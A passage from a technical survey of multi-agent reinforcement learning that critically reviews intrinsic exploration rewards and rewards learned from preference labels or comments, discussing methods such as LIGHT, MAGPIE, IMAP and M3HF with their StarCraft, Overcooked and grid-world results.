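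The origin of the rules also complicates the comparison with the baselines. The recorded expert teams on the three-marine map had an average return of 19.9, close to SMAC's maximum of 20, which suggests that they had trained with the usual dense reward. If LIGHT's rules draw on those recordings, LIGHT benefits indirectly from up to two million steps of earlier training under easier conditions, including on two of the maps used to test it, while the baselines start with no prior training. This would be a legitimate use of prior knowledge, since a human expert would also have practised. But the learning curves count only LIGHT's own steps, so they would understate the total training behind its performance.

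In 100 test episodes on each of two maps, LIGHT's agents followed human knowledge more often than QMIX's. But Wu and colleagues measured this against the same rules they had trained LIGHT's agents to follow. The result confirms that the training had its intended effect, which was not guaranteed given how indirect the reward is, but it is not evidence that the agents have picked up human judgement more broadly. To test that, one could leave some rules out of training and check whether the agents follow them anyway, or compare the agents' choices with those of human players in situations no rule covers.

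The other behavioural result is that LIGHT's battles were shorter on average than QMIX's. With four marines on each side, LIGHT's episodes lasted 21.64 steps and QMIX's 25.05. With two marines against a zealot, the averages were 34.38 and 34.91. Wu and colleagues conclude that LIGHT has found a better policy. The first difference is about 14%, but the second is only about half a step and could easily be noise. Episode length is also a doubtful measure of quality, because success in SMAC is measured by battles won, and a quick defeat also produces a short episode.

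There is another reason for caution, though it is inferred from the formula and Wu and colleagues did not test it. LIGHT's intrinsic reward is never positive, so every additional step adds a penalty unless all the agents agree perfectly with the rules. If the average distance stayed at 0.85, ending a battle three steps sooner would avoid a penalty of about $2.55\lambda$, whether or not the team had fought any better. An arbitrary penalty on every step would have a similar effect without any expertise. This probably doesn't explain LIGHT's higher win rate, since the version with random probabilities also received a reward that was never positive and did worse. But it could explain some of the difference in battle length. Training a QMIX team with a fixed penalty per step would be a simple comparison.

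In one of the battles that Wu and colleagues plot, a marine's intrinsic reward becomes strongly negative once the marine dies. Similarly, then, LIGHT may partly be teaching agents to stay alive, which is useful in a battle but takes little expertise to know.

### Exploring without an expert

The experiments didn't compare LIGHT with a standard novelty reward, so they can't show whether expert rules direct exploration better than a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Novelty rewards need no expert, but using them in a team requires deciding which agents a state must be new to.

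*Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) gives each agent its own measure of novelty, $1/N^{0.7}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited a place. The paper combines these measures in several ways. Suppose agent 1 enters a room for the first time, and agent 2 has been there 100 times. The room's novelty is 1 for agent 1 and 0.04 for agent 2. An *independent* reward gives agent 1 its own value of 1. A *minimum* reward gives it 0.04 because agent 2 already knows the room, so agent 1 does better to look elsewhere.

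Iqbal and Sha define three more types. *Covering* rewards an agent for visiting places that are newer to it than to the average teammate, which keeps the agents moving around. *Burrowing* rewards an agent for visiting places that are less new to it than to the others, which makes each agent continue into its own part of the map until it reaches a dead end. In *leader-follower*, one agent burrows and the others cover the area it has opened up.

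They compared the rewards in a grid world with hidden treasures, where agents sometimes slip into a random move and can fall through "wormholes" that return them to the start. In one task, the agents together have to collect every treasure. In another, they must all collect the same one, and in a third, each has to collect the treasure assigned to it. The table gives the average number of treasures that two agents found, over six runs:

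| Intrinsic reward | Collect every treasure | All collect the same one | Each collects its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | 2.00 | 1.39 |
| Minimum | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Covering | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Burrowing | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Leader-follower | 0.18 | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| Learned selection | 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

No single type of intrinsic reward works well on every task. The burrowing reward is nearly perfect when the agents should spread out but mediocre when they should stay together, and the independent reward shows the opposite pattern. A person who knows that the treasures are scattered could choose a suitable reward in advance, so even "task-independent" exploration leaves an important decision to someone who understands the task.

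The last row of the table shows Iqbal and Sha's attempt to automate that decision. Their system trains one set of policies for each type of reward, and all the sets learn from the same stored experience. A selector chooses which set acts in each episode, gradually favouring those with the highest task return. This works well for two agents, but when three agents had to collect the same treasure, the selector averaged 1.80 and leader-follower averaged 3.00. Iqbal and Sha suggest that some exploration strategies need commitment from the start, and that trying all of them makes the good ones less effective. The selector also has no basis for choosing until at least one set of policies earns some task reward.

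Curiosity, which rewards agents for reaching situations they predict badly, also helps in some settings and hurts in others. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues, 2022) added it to COMA in a navigation task that gives a reward only when all agents are near their assigned landmarks at the same time. With four agents heading for one landmark, COMA alone had a normalized score of 0.41. Rewarding each agent for its own prediction errors raised the score to 0.68, but rewarding it for the smallest error among all the agents' predictors reduced the score to zero. When the landmarks were at opposite ends of the map, the individual reward lowered COMA's score from 0.31 to 0.16, while the minimum-error reward raised it to 0.53.

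An exploration reward that doesn't suit the task can therefore be worse than none, as in the worked example. Delos Reyes and colleagues propose giving each agent the sum of two prediction errors, one for its own next observation and one for the whole team's. This reward scored 0.68 and 0.66 on the two tasks, at least as good as every alternative on both. The four-agent results come from only five seeds and vary a lot between runs, but the two-agent version, with ten seeds, shows the same overall pattern.

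Newer methods are designed to credit each agent for its part in the team's exploration. *MIR* (2025) rewards an agent for the novelty of what its teammates observe. This would suit the door-and-switches task, where the agent on the switch sees nothing new but lets its teammate enter the next room. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) estimates what an agent itself added to the team's coverage by comparing the likelihood of its actual observation with that of an alternative observation.

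All these rewards have a weakness when cooperation takes practice. Takeuchi and Takadama (2025), in *Action-Based Intrinsic Reward Design*, point out that agents may have to repeat a manoeuvre many times before its value becomes clear, but a novelty reward shrinks with each repetition and leads them to try something else. They added two rewards based on the agents' own action values to an existing novelty method and tested them on a hard SMAC map, where six ranged units face eight stronger ones.

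Both additions raised the average win rate over 30 seeds. But the first version beat the original method on only 17 seeds, tied on 2 and lost on 11, while the second won on 18 and lost on 12. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur by chance about a third of the time. The clearest benefit was that the second version's results varied less between seeds.

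Another approach combines novelty with a task-related reward. Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran tried this in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. They tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on each other's clues. They used two intrinsic rewards, a novelty bonus and a learned reward that the system keeps adjusting so that training on it increases the task return. This kind of learned reward needs some task reward to learn from, and the novelty bonus was meant to help the agents find it.

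The combination had the highest average score over ten seeds. It was significantly better than PPO, the underlying learning method, with only the task reward ($p = 0.013$), and better than PPO with only the learned reward added ($p = 0.011$). Its advantage over PPO with only novelty added was not significant ($p = 0.061$). The best weights were 0.495 each for the task reward and novelty, and 0.01 for the learned reward, the smallest weight Jayakody and colleagues tried. So most of the improvement may well come from novelty. Neither intrinsic reward contains human knowledge, so we can't tell from this study how such knowledge would have done in place of the learned reward.

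### Faster learning, worse final policies

A reward that helps a team find good behaviour can later stop it from settling on the best behaviour. Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019) designed a hunting task that shows this in *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Four agents start in the middle row of a grid 41 squares high and 10 wide, and each sees only the 5 × 5 patch around itself. One prey animal lives at the top, on the "mountain", and another at the bottom, in the "valley". The agents must surround an animal to catch it. The mountain prey is worth 10 and the valley prey 5, and the episode ends with the first catch.

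In this task, half of all upward moves fail, so agents that wander at random tend to drift down to the valley. If they catch the prey there, they earn 5 but lose the chance of earning 10. To find the better solution, they have to keep exploring uphill.

Böhmer and colleagues first trained agents that learn independently, with and without a novelty reward, using eight seeds. The novelty reward sped up learning but prevented the agents from reaching the best policy. Novelty rewards are unreliable because, in a large environment, the system can only estimate how often an agent has been in a situation. An agent that sees a small part of the world may also mistake a familiar place for a new one, and when something unexpected happens, it is often unclear which agent caused it. These errors matter little while almost any exploration is useful, but they matter more when the agents should be settling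 on the mountain prey and the novelty reward still pulls them elsewhere.

The remedy is to withhold the intrinsic reward from the agents that will be used after training. During training, Böhmer and colleagues add a central controller that observes the full state and is the only learner to receive the novelty reward. In each episode, either the controller or the ordinary agents act, chosen at random with equal probability. The ordinary agents learn from all the recorded episodes, but only from the task reward. The researchers discard the controller after training.

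The ordinary agents need to control some of the episodes themselves. If they learned only from the central controller's play, a single deviation from it could lead them into situations they had never encountered. When the agents and the controller each controlled half of the episodes, the agents learned even faster than those that received the novelty reward directly, and in tests they reached the best policy without the instability. The team still showed the suboptimal behaviour during training, because the central controller kept seeking novelty in its half of the episodes.

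The central controller's intrinsic reward could be based on expert rules instead of novelty. The ordinary agents would then benefit from the experience the controller gathered without being rewarded for following the rules. This would suit a preference meant as guidance but not one meant as an objective, because the agents that remain after training would have no lasting incentive to satisfy it.

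The remedy also has practical limits. It requires a learning method that can use experience generated by a different policy, as Q-learning can, so MAPPO would need changes to use it. The central controller may rely on information that the ordinary agents lack, and they may be unable to reproduce some of what it demonstrates. Böhmer and colleagues tested the remedy on a single task with independent learners, and left VDN and QMIX for later work.

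More recent work suggests that the underlying problem persists. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, trained MAPPO on the plain weighted sum of task and exploration rewards, with weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 1. In one task, eight agents, four on each side, have to pass each other in a narrow corridor. A weight of 0.1 worked well, but 0.02 and 1 led to worse results. Someone using the weighted sum would have to find the right weight by trial and error for each new task.

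Their alternative, EFXplorer, has no such weight. It gives each agent an exploration budget, a target for how much novelty reward to collect. At each step it compares two numbers: how much better than usual the joint action is for the task, and how far the agent's expected novelty reward exceeds the budget. The learning update follows the smaller one. An agent therefore learns from the task reward when it is exploring plenty but harming the task, and from the novelty reward when it is doing well at the task but falling short of its budget. The budget rises only after attempts in which the team's task return beats a running average of its best results. Over five seeds, EFXplorer remained competitive on all the tasks in that comparison, while the weighted sum did well only with the right weight.

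This protects what a team has already learned, but it is less obviously useful before the first success. If every attempt returns zero, no attempt beats the running average, and under these formulas the budget stays at its initial value. The corridor task avoids this problem because its reward depends on each agent's distance from its goal and so provides information at every step. With a reward as rare as the one in the worked example, the team would still depend on its initial budget, luck, or someone who knows roughly where to look.

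## Rewards learned from comparing team behaviour

A training system can turn many preference labels into a reward for every step, even when nobody could write that reward as a rule. For a team of agents, the designer also has to decide whose behaviour the evaluator compares.

### From labels to a reward for each step

A *trajectory*, written $\sigma$, is the record of the states and joint actions in one attempt, and a segment is a stretch of one. Evaluators judge whole trajectories or segments, but agents learn fastest from a reward at each step. The usual approach assumes that some reward function $\hat r(s, \mathbf{a})$ lies behind the evaluator's choices, and that a trajectory with a larger total tends to win:

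$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, \hat r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives each trajectory a positive strength. The probability that a trajectory wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths. Using $e^{S(\sigma)}$ as the strength keeps it positive even when the total is negative:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)} + e^{S(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2))}}$$

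The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% for a lead of 1, and 95% for a lead of 3. The same formula describes an evaluator who perceives each total with a random error (from a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side) and picks the one that looks larger.

If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over all pairs of a winner $\sigma^w$ and a loser $\sigma^l$:

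$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = \sum_{(\sigma^w, \sigma^l)} \ln P(\sigma^w \succ \sigma^l)$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make this log-likelihood as large as possible.

Suppose an evaluator compares two three-step attempts in Overcooked. In attempt A, a cook adds an onion in each of the first two steps, and both cooks wait in the third. In attempt B, a cook adds an onion in the first step, and both wait in the next two. Let $p$ be the reward for a step with an onion and $w$ the reward for a step of waiting. Ignoring discounting, A's total is $2p + w$ and B's is $p + 2w$, so A leads by $p - w$.

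Both rewards start at zero, which gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. The evaluator prefers A. With a learning rate of 1, each update changes the reward for a kind of step by $1 - P$ times how many more times that step occurs in the winner than in the loser. The first update raises $p$ to 0.5 and lowers $w$ to −0.5, so $P$ rises to 0.73. The second update moves each reward another 0.27 in the same direction, which raises $P$ to 0.82. The cooks can now earn a reward for each onion, long before anyone delivers a soup.

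With a single label, the gap between $p$ and $w$ would keep growing throughout training. The gap stays finite when evaluators disagree. For example, if three of four evaluators prefer A, the best fit has $P = 0.75$, which means $p - w = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

### What the labels leave open

Labels cannot identify a constant $c$ added to every trajectory's total reward, because $c$ cancels in the difference between two totals. Bui and colleagues prove that adding $c$ changes every policy's expected return by exactly $c$, so the best policies remain the best.

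A constant added to the reward at every *step* can be harmful if the evaluator only compares segments of equal length. The labels above fit $p = 0.55$ and $w = -0.55$, but they fit $p = 2.10$ and $w = 1$ equally well. If the episode ends with the first delivery, cooks trained on the first pair have a reason to deliver quickly. With the second pair, waiting earns 1 per step, so the cooks may collect the most reward by never delivering anything.

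The labels may also contain too little information about how much better one attempt is than another. Suppose an evaluator always prefers more soups, and a reward model assigns totals of 0, 5 and 6 to attempts with no soup, one soup and two soups. The model ranks every pair correctly. However, it can still misjudge teams whose results vary. If one team always delivers one soup and another delivers two soups 60% of the time and none otherwise, the second team averages more soups (1.2 against 1) but a lower learned return (3.6 against 5). Training on this reward would favour the worse team. A script that never errs provides no evidence about the size of a difference, while an evaluator who is sometimes unsure provides some, because under the Bradley-Terry model labels disagree more often when two attempts are close in value.

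Preference labels apply to whole attempts, so they don't show which step or which agent deserves the credit. If every winning attempt in the data contains both a fetched dish and an extra onion, any split of the reward between the two fits the labels equally well. Likewise, if one cook always chops while the other carries, any split between the cooks fits equally well. More varied comparisons reduce this ambiguity, and the structure of the reward model determines the split where ambiguity remains.

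Finally, if every attempt so far has failed, labels based on a win-or-lose score can't show which attempt was better. A person, or a script that uses more than the final score, could still identify which failure came closer to winning.

### Three ways to compare a team

The simplest approach is to ask the evaluator to compare two attempts by the whole team, as in *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) and *O-MAPL*. Each pair needs only one judgement, but the evaluator has to follow every agent at once. The agents can have completely different jobs because the evaluator doesn't compare them with each other. However, the learning model has to divide that one judgement among all the agents and steps to estimate what each contributed. *Decoding Global Preferences* uses a transformer, a type of neural network that can learn which steps and agents depend on each other. *O-MAPL*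 builds the team's value from one term per agent.

A second method compares teammates within the same attempt. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024) do this in *DPM*, alongside comparisons of whole attempts. A label might record that one marine contributed more to a battle than another. This addresses credit assignment directly, but a five-agent team has ten possible pairs to compare in each attempt. The method also assumes that agents are comparable, which seems reasonable for five identical marines. Mu and colleagues object that it makes little sense for agents with different roles, such as a robot that explores and another that guards one spot. Even the most useful agent in a hopeless attempt may have played badly, which is a good reason to compare whole attempts as well.

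MAGPIE, the method of Mu and colleagues, gives each agent its own expert, which compares two segments by that agent's contribution. The agents can therefore differ from each other, but a team of $n$ agents needs $n$ judgements per pair. In the experiments, the experts were scripts, and each labelled 300 pairs per feedback session. For three agents, that makes 900 judgements, which would be two and a half hours of human work at ten seconds each, and the sessions recur throughout training.

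### MAGPIE: one expert per agent

MAGPIE fits one Bradley-Terry reward model $\hat r^i$ to each expert's labels, then trains the team on the sum:

$$\hat r(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r^i(s, \mathbf{a})$$

Each model takes the full state and the joint action as input, so an agent's reward can depend on what its teammates do. The system collects new labels as the team improves and recalculates the rewards of stored experience whenever the models change.

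The theory makes seven assumptions. Each expert has consistent preferences between any two segments of equal length and is available to state them. The task has a bounded true team reward. With the teammates' policies held fixed, an expert prefers a change in their agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's expected return. Each expert's preferences correspond to a local reward, and the true team reward is a smooth function of these local rewards. Lastly, when a change raises one agent's local return, the gain exceeds any combined loss to the teammates.

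The theory depends mostly on the assumption about expected team return, which undercuts part of the motivation for MAGPIE. An expert who always knows whether a change by one agent helps the team is assessing the whole team, which MAGPIE is supposed to spare experts from doing. The assumption also doesn't account for the fact that a better policy can produce a worse segment by chance. One of the paper's corollaries shows how long segments might have to be for truncation alone not to mislead an expert. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and a difference in return of at least 1 between segments, the bound is about 527 steps, while the experiments used segments of 3 to 20 steps.

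Under these assumptions, and with perfectly learned local rewards, Mu and colleagues prove that any joint policy that maximizes the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. No agent could then raise the team's return by changing its own policy alone. With imperfect rewards the result is approximate. If each agent's learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_r$ at every step, an agent can gain at most

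$$\epsilon = \frac{2 n \epsilon_r}{1 - \gamma}$$

by deviating. For three agents, $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of at most 0.01, that is 6, so small errors per step can add up. The approximate result also assumes that every agent's reward model has the same scale. Labels from scripts don't ensure this, and an agent whose model happens to have a larger scale counts for more in the sum.

An equilibrium may not be the team's best outcome. The climbing game has two equilibria. In one, agent 1 picks row 2, agent 2 picks column 2, and both receive 7. Agent 1 would get 6 or −30 by switching rows, and agent 2 would get −30 or 0 by switching columns, so neither gains by switching alone. The other equilibrium, row 3 and column 1, gives both 11, but they can only reach it by switching together. A guarantee that covers only one agent switching at a time therefore does not rule out getting stuck at 7.

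MAGPIE's learning curves were close to those of QMIX trained on the true reward. The tests included three small coordination games. In one, three agents must each cover a different landmark without colliding, and MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly than QMIX and ended slightly lower. In a game where a stationary speaker tells a listener which landmark to visit, the curves nearly coincided. MAGPIE also matched QMIX in a simulated three-stage phone factory, where each agent sets the speed of one stage and the team earns reward for finished phones and loses it for overflowing buffers and energy use.

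These results show that MAGPIE can recover a useful reward from labels, but the labels were unusually informative. In the landmark game, the scripts scored agents by their distance to the landmarks and by collisions, the same things the true reward measures. The true rewards are also dense, so the experiments don't test whether comparisons help a team find a rare success.

MAGPIE also beat two methods that compare whole-team behaviour, including the one by Zhu and colleagues. But whenever the individual experts disagreed about a pair, Mu and colleagues gave the whole-team methods a random label to simulate an overloaded evaluator. A real evaluator might well find such pairs harder to judge, but would presumably do better than chance. The comparison shows that random labels are harmful, but not how many mistakes people would make.

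### How IMAP learns from wins and losses

IMAP, by Bui and colleagues, starts from a sparse task reward of +1 for winning a StarCraft battle and −1 for losing. The current team fights a batch of battles, and the system forms pairs from them. IMAP-Rule selects the battle with the higher task score in each pair, while IMAP-LLM uses a language model to choose. The system then updates its learned reward from these choices, uses that reward to update the team, and starts the next batch.

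IMAP does not train a separate network to output the reward. It learns Q-values and calculates the reward from them. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's Q-value leaves the immediate reward:

$$\hat r(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[ V_{tot}(s') \right], \qquad V_{tot}(s) = \beta \ln \sum_{\mathbf{a}} e^{Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) / \beta}$$

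$V_{tot}$ is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values over joint actions, and it approaches the largest Q-value as $\beta$ shrinks. If an action has a Q-value of 5 and leads to a state with a value of 4, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ its reward is $5 - 3.96 = 1.04$. IMAP puts rewards calculated this way into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the Q-values to fit the labels. An extra term in the training objective keeps the rewards from growing without limit.

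Bui and colleagues argue that Q-values reflect how actions affect later states, while an ordinary reward model does not. But they note that every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. Without further restrictions, the two approaches can therefore express the same rewards, so any advantage must come from how well the networks learn.

IMAP does add a restriction, by building the team's values from one network per agent:

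$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i w_i \, q_i(o_i, a_i) + b, \qquad V_{tot} = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(o_i) + b$$

Because the same weights appear in both sums, the team's reward also splits into individual rewards, $r_i = q_i - \gamma v_i'$, where $v_i'$ is agent $i$'s value at its next observation. IMAP can therefore derive a reward for each agent from labels about the whole team. Like VDN and QMIX, it can't exactly represent the climbing game.

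IMAP then trains the policies with a modified version of MAPPO. MAPPO trains every actor on the same *advantage*, the amount by which the outcome exceeded the critic's estimate. IMAP uses this global advantage to train the critic, but trains each actor on a local advantage, calculated from that agent's own reward and the change in the critic's estimate for the team. If one marine retreats sensibly while another wastes its shots, their actors can receive different signals.

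Bui and colleagues present a proof that these local updates add up to the correct update for the whole team. The proof leaves out any effect that one agent's action has on a teammate's local advantage. Such effects are common in cooperative tasks. For example, a cook who passes an onion across the counter makes the other cook's next steps more valuable. The local updates may still work well, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

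The experiments give better support. In each of four tasks where several agents control the joints of one simulated robot, local advantages scored higher than a shared one. The average score rose from 296 to 361 for a hopping robot and from 3,329 to 3,854 for a running one.

### What IMAP gains, and where the gain comes from

The main tests used nine SMACv2 scenarios with three kinds of units (Protoss, Terran and Zerg). The table gives average win rates over five seeds. "Task reward only" is MAPPO trained on wins and losses. "Ordinary reward model" is MAPPO trained on a Bradley-Terry reward without IMAP's Q-values or local advantages.

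| Scenario | Task reward only | Ordinary reward model | IMAP, task-score labels | IMAP, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 v 5 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| Protoss, 10 v 10 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 33.6 | 37.8 |
| Protoss, 10 v 11 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 25.2 |
| Terran, 5 v 5 | 32.0 | 38.1 | 46.8 | 55.5 |
| Terran, 10 v 10 | 23.1 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
| Terran, 10 v 11 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
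| Zerg, 5 v 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 43.8 |
| Zerg, 10 v 10 | 10.4 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| Zerg, 10 v 11 | 4.6 | 8.7 | 17.2 | 18.4 |

Averaged over the nine scenarios, IMAP with task-score labels has a win rate 22.7 percentage points higher than MAPPO with the task reward alone. The language model's labels add another 3.4 points on average, with changes ranging from −0.1 to +8.7. So most of the gain requires no judgement beyond the task's own definition of success. The ordinary reward model, which turns a single result at the end of a battle into a signal at every step, accounts for about 12 of the 22.7 points. The rest of IMAP, which makes better use of that signal, accounts for about 10.

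Some of this gain may not come from the comparisons. IMAP keeps its labels in a buffer and can train on them repeatedly, whereas MAPPO uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it. When wins are rare, reusing them could help a lot. A baseline that stored and replayed old wins would separate the two effects. Bui and colleagues also argue that learning from comparisons is more robust than predicting the final score directly, but none of their baselines predicts the score.

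IMAP-Rule needs the team to win some battles. If it loses them all, every score is −1 and the rule has no basis for preferring one battle over another. The zeros in the table are results after training, so MAPPO's teams may have won some battles during training. Presumably the teams won occasionally early in training, helped by SMACv2's random armies and starting positions, and IMAP learned more from those wins. In a task where random play almost never succeeds, task-score labels would help no more than the task reward.

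The language model can rank two defeats because its prompt contains more information about them. The sample prompt lists each unit's remaining health, the deaths on both sides and the number of steps. It doesn't describe the units' movements, so the model could not judge from it whether they kept formation, although Bui and colleagues give this as an example of what language models can add. The prompt also tells the model to prefer battles that keep allies healthy and reduce the enemy's health and, if the battles are otherwise similar, to choose the shorter one. A few lines of code could apply much the same criteria to the same numbers. Without a comparison with such code, it is unclear whether even the extra 3.4 points come from the model's judgement or just from the additional information.

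Preference labels from a weak language model can produce worse results than labels based on task score. On the three 5 v 5 maps, Bui and colleagues tried labels from a language model with only 270 million parameters. Win rates were 31.0%, 32.7% and 27.8%, each at least 13 points below IMAP with task-score labels. Labels from two models with about 4 billion parameters did as well as the task-score labels or better.

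IMAP trains the critic and the actors only on the learned reward, which replaces the task reward, so there is no weight $\lambda$ to choose. In IMAP-Rule, the result of a battle affects the policies only through the labels used to train the reward model. An error in the learned reward can therefore persist until it has made the team lose enough battles for the labels to correct it.

When a language model supplies the labels, even this indirect correction depends on that model's preferences. If it favours survival as well as winning, the team will learn to pursue survival too, so a preference the designer meant as guidance can become an objective. Bui and colleagues report only win rates, so their tests don't show whether IMAP-LLM's units survived more often.

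### Comments instead of choices

A choice between two attempts contains very little information, while a comment can identify both the mistake and the agent that made it. Wang and colleagues' M3HF turns comments into reward terms and adjusts each term's weight to handle advice of mixed quality.

Each agent has a pool of reward terms, which initially contains only the task reward. Each new comment adds a term with a starting weight of roughly one over the size of the pool. The system multiplies the existing weights by a decay factor that shrinks older terms more, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If the team does better on the task reward after the next round of training, the system raises the newest term's weight by a fixed amount. Otherwise, it lowers the weight by the same amount, but not below zero.

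Taken literally, these formulas also shrink the weight of the task reward, since it is the oldest term in the pool. With a decay factor of 0.9, and ignoring the performance adjustments, its weight would fall from 1 to about 0.64 after the first comment and 0.14 after the fifth. So although M3HF adds to the task reward, the added terms may gradually come close to replacing it.

Wang and colleagues tested M3HF with three agents acting as chefs who have to make a salad. The hardest recipe needs lettuce, onion and tomato, and in one kitchen a counter separates the agents. There, the full method averaged a return of 102.7 over three seeds. The return fell to 68.7 without the performance-based weights, and to 45.3 without the step that assigns comments to agents and builds structured rewards from them. With only a single round of comments at the start, it was 43.1. Later comments probably helped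 because a person can only point out that two chefs keep blocking each other after seeing them do it.

The comparison with hand-written rewards is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote three intrinsic rewards for the same kitchen, and the best one rewarded agents for picking up or chopping any ingredient. Agents trained with it reached a return of 94.9 by the end of training, against 27.4 for the underlying learning method alone. M3HF's return in this comparison is 164.8 after less than half of the training, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from its other figure for M3HF, 102.7. If 164.8 is representative, comments were far better than a simple event bonus, but if 102.7 is, the difference is within the variation between runs.

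To test the effect of bad feedback, Wang and colleagues told the system after every round that the agents had completed the task and that there was "Nothing to improve". It performed slightly worse than the underlying method. This result is reassuring, but the test was not severe, because the comment was wrong without recommending anything harmful. Confident bad advice, corrupted labels or experts who contradict each other would be harder to handle.

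The paper also proves that useless comments, however many there are, can lower the team's performance by at most a bounded amount, provided the system can measure performance on the original reward accurately. That condition matters when rewards are sparse, because good advice may bring a team that has never delivered a salad closer to delivering one without changing its return. The rule then lowers the weight of that advice, just as it would for bad advice. The salad task partly avoids this problem by also giving a reward of 10 for each chopped vegetable.

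Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, which watched the same recordings. Its comments, such as suggestions to improve coordination, were too vague to help much. Models have advanced so much since then that this result is weak evidence of what current ones could do.

### Which comparisons a team needs

The range of behaviour in a reward model's labels limits how reliable the model can be. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Natalia Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how wide that range must be when a team learns from a fixed collection of comparisons. Data that covers one good policy can be enough for a single agent, but they show that it is not enough for finding a Nash equilibrium among several agents. The data should also cover *unilateral deviations*, in which one agent departs from the equilibrium while the others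 keep to it.

In the climbing game, suppose all the data come from pairs who chose row 3 and column 1. These data are equally consistent with a game in which agent 1 would get 0 by switching to row 1 and one in which it would get 20. To establish that neither agent should switch, the learner also needs data on the other two cells in column 1 and the other two in row 3, for a total of five cells out of nine. The share of cells needed falls quickly as the team grows. For five agents with six actions each, one joint action and its unilateral deviations make up 26 of the 7,776 possibilities.

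Recordings of expert teams are therefore a poor dataset if the experts never make mistakes. It helps to include attempts in which one teammate does something odd and the others carry on. Ordinary exploration produces many of these. If three agents each choose at random with probability $\epsilon = 0.05$, exactly one does so on about 14% of steps, and more than one on less than 1%.

The same coverage can still leave a team at a poor equilibrium. Data on row 2, column 2 and its unilateral deviations would correctly show that neither agent should move away from the 7 on its own, but would not include the cell worth 11. Finding that cell takes data in which both agents change their actions at once, which cautious exploration rarely produces.

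Experiments with teams of language models suggest that it also matters whether the agents could produce the preferred behaviour themselves. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents MAPL, a framework unrelated to *O-MAPL*. Two small models work on a task, a "comparator" produces a rival solution, and the better of the two is labelled, in these experiments by hand-written scoring functions. One version of MAPL fits a reward model and then trains the agents on it. The other skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred solutions more probable and the rejected ones less probable, relative to the original models.

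The table shows results for agents that work without seeing each other's context. The summary rows give a quality score, and the other rows give the percentage of solutions that pass.

| Task | No training | Learned reward | Direct training | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing posts | 22.9 | 86.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Writing code | 50.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 71.3 |
| Calling software functions | 12.8 | 22.7 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
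| Planning trips | 66.2 | 70.5 | 41.5 | 76.2 |

Labels nearly match the true reward on summaries but achieve only about half its success rate on function calls. Direct training made the travel planners considerably worse than before.

Liu and colleagues found that learned rewards worked better when the comparisons were collected as the agents improved. In the function-calling task, the success rate was 7.5% with a reward learned from 80 pairs collected in advance and 14.8% with one learned from 80 pairs collected over four rounds. It rose to 22.7% when the system also kept pairs from earlier rounds at a reduced weight.

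Stronger or better-informed comparators did not reliably help. When the comparator could see both agents' information, the code-writing team's pass rate with a learned reward fell from 61.0% to 20.3%. A comparator four times the agents' size lowered the summary score from 86.3 to 66.5, although a much stronger model from another family slightly raised the pass rate for code. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to a gap between what the comparator does and what the agents can do. Agents can learn little from a label that favours a solution requiring information they lack.

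The choice of learning algorithm also affected the results. With the true reward, a method that trains a centralized critic did best on three of the four tasks. With a learned reward, its summary score was only 23.9, about the same as with no training. The method in the table has no critic and compares several attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues suggest that a critic adds its own errors to those of a reward model that is inaccurate and keeps changing. This doesn't always happen, since IMAP's critic did well in StarCraft under similar conditions, but a method that works best with a true reward may not be the best choice for a learned one.

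## Adding rewards without changing which team behaviour is best

As with the two soup strategies in Overcooked, a large enough weight can put the worse plan for the task ahead. Suppose a team can follow plan A, which earns 10 points of task reward and 3 of intrinsic reward, or plan B, which earns 8 and 4. Plan B comes out ahead when

$$8 + 4\lambda > 10 + 3\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 2$$

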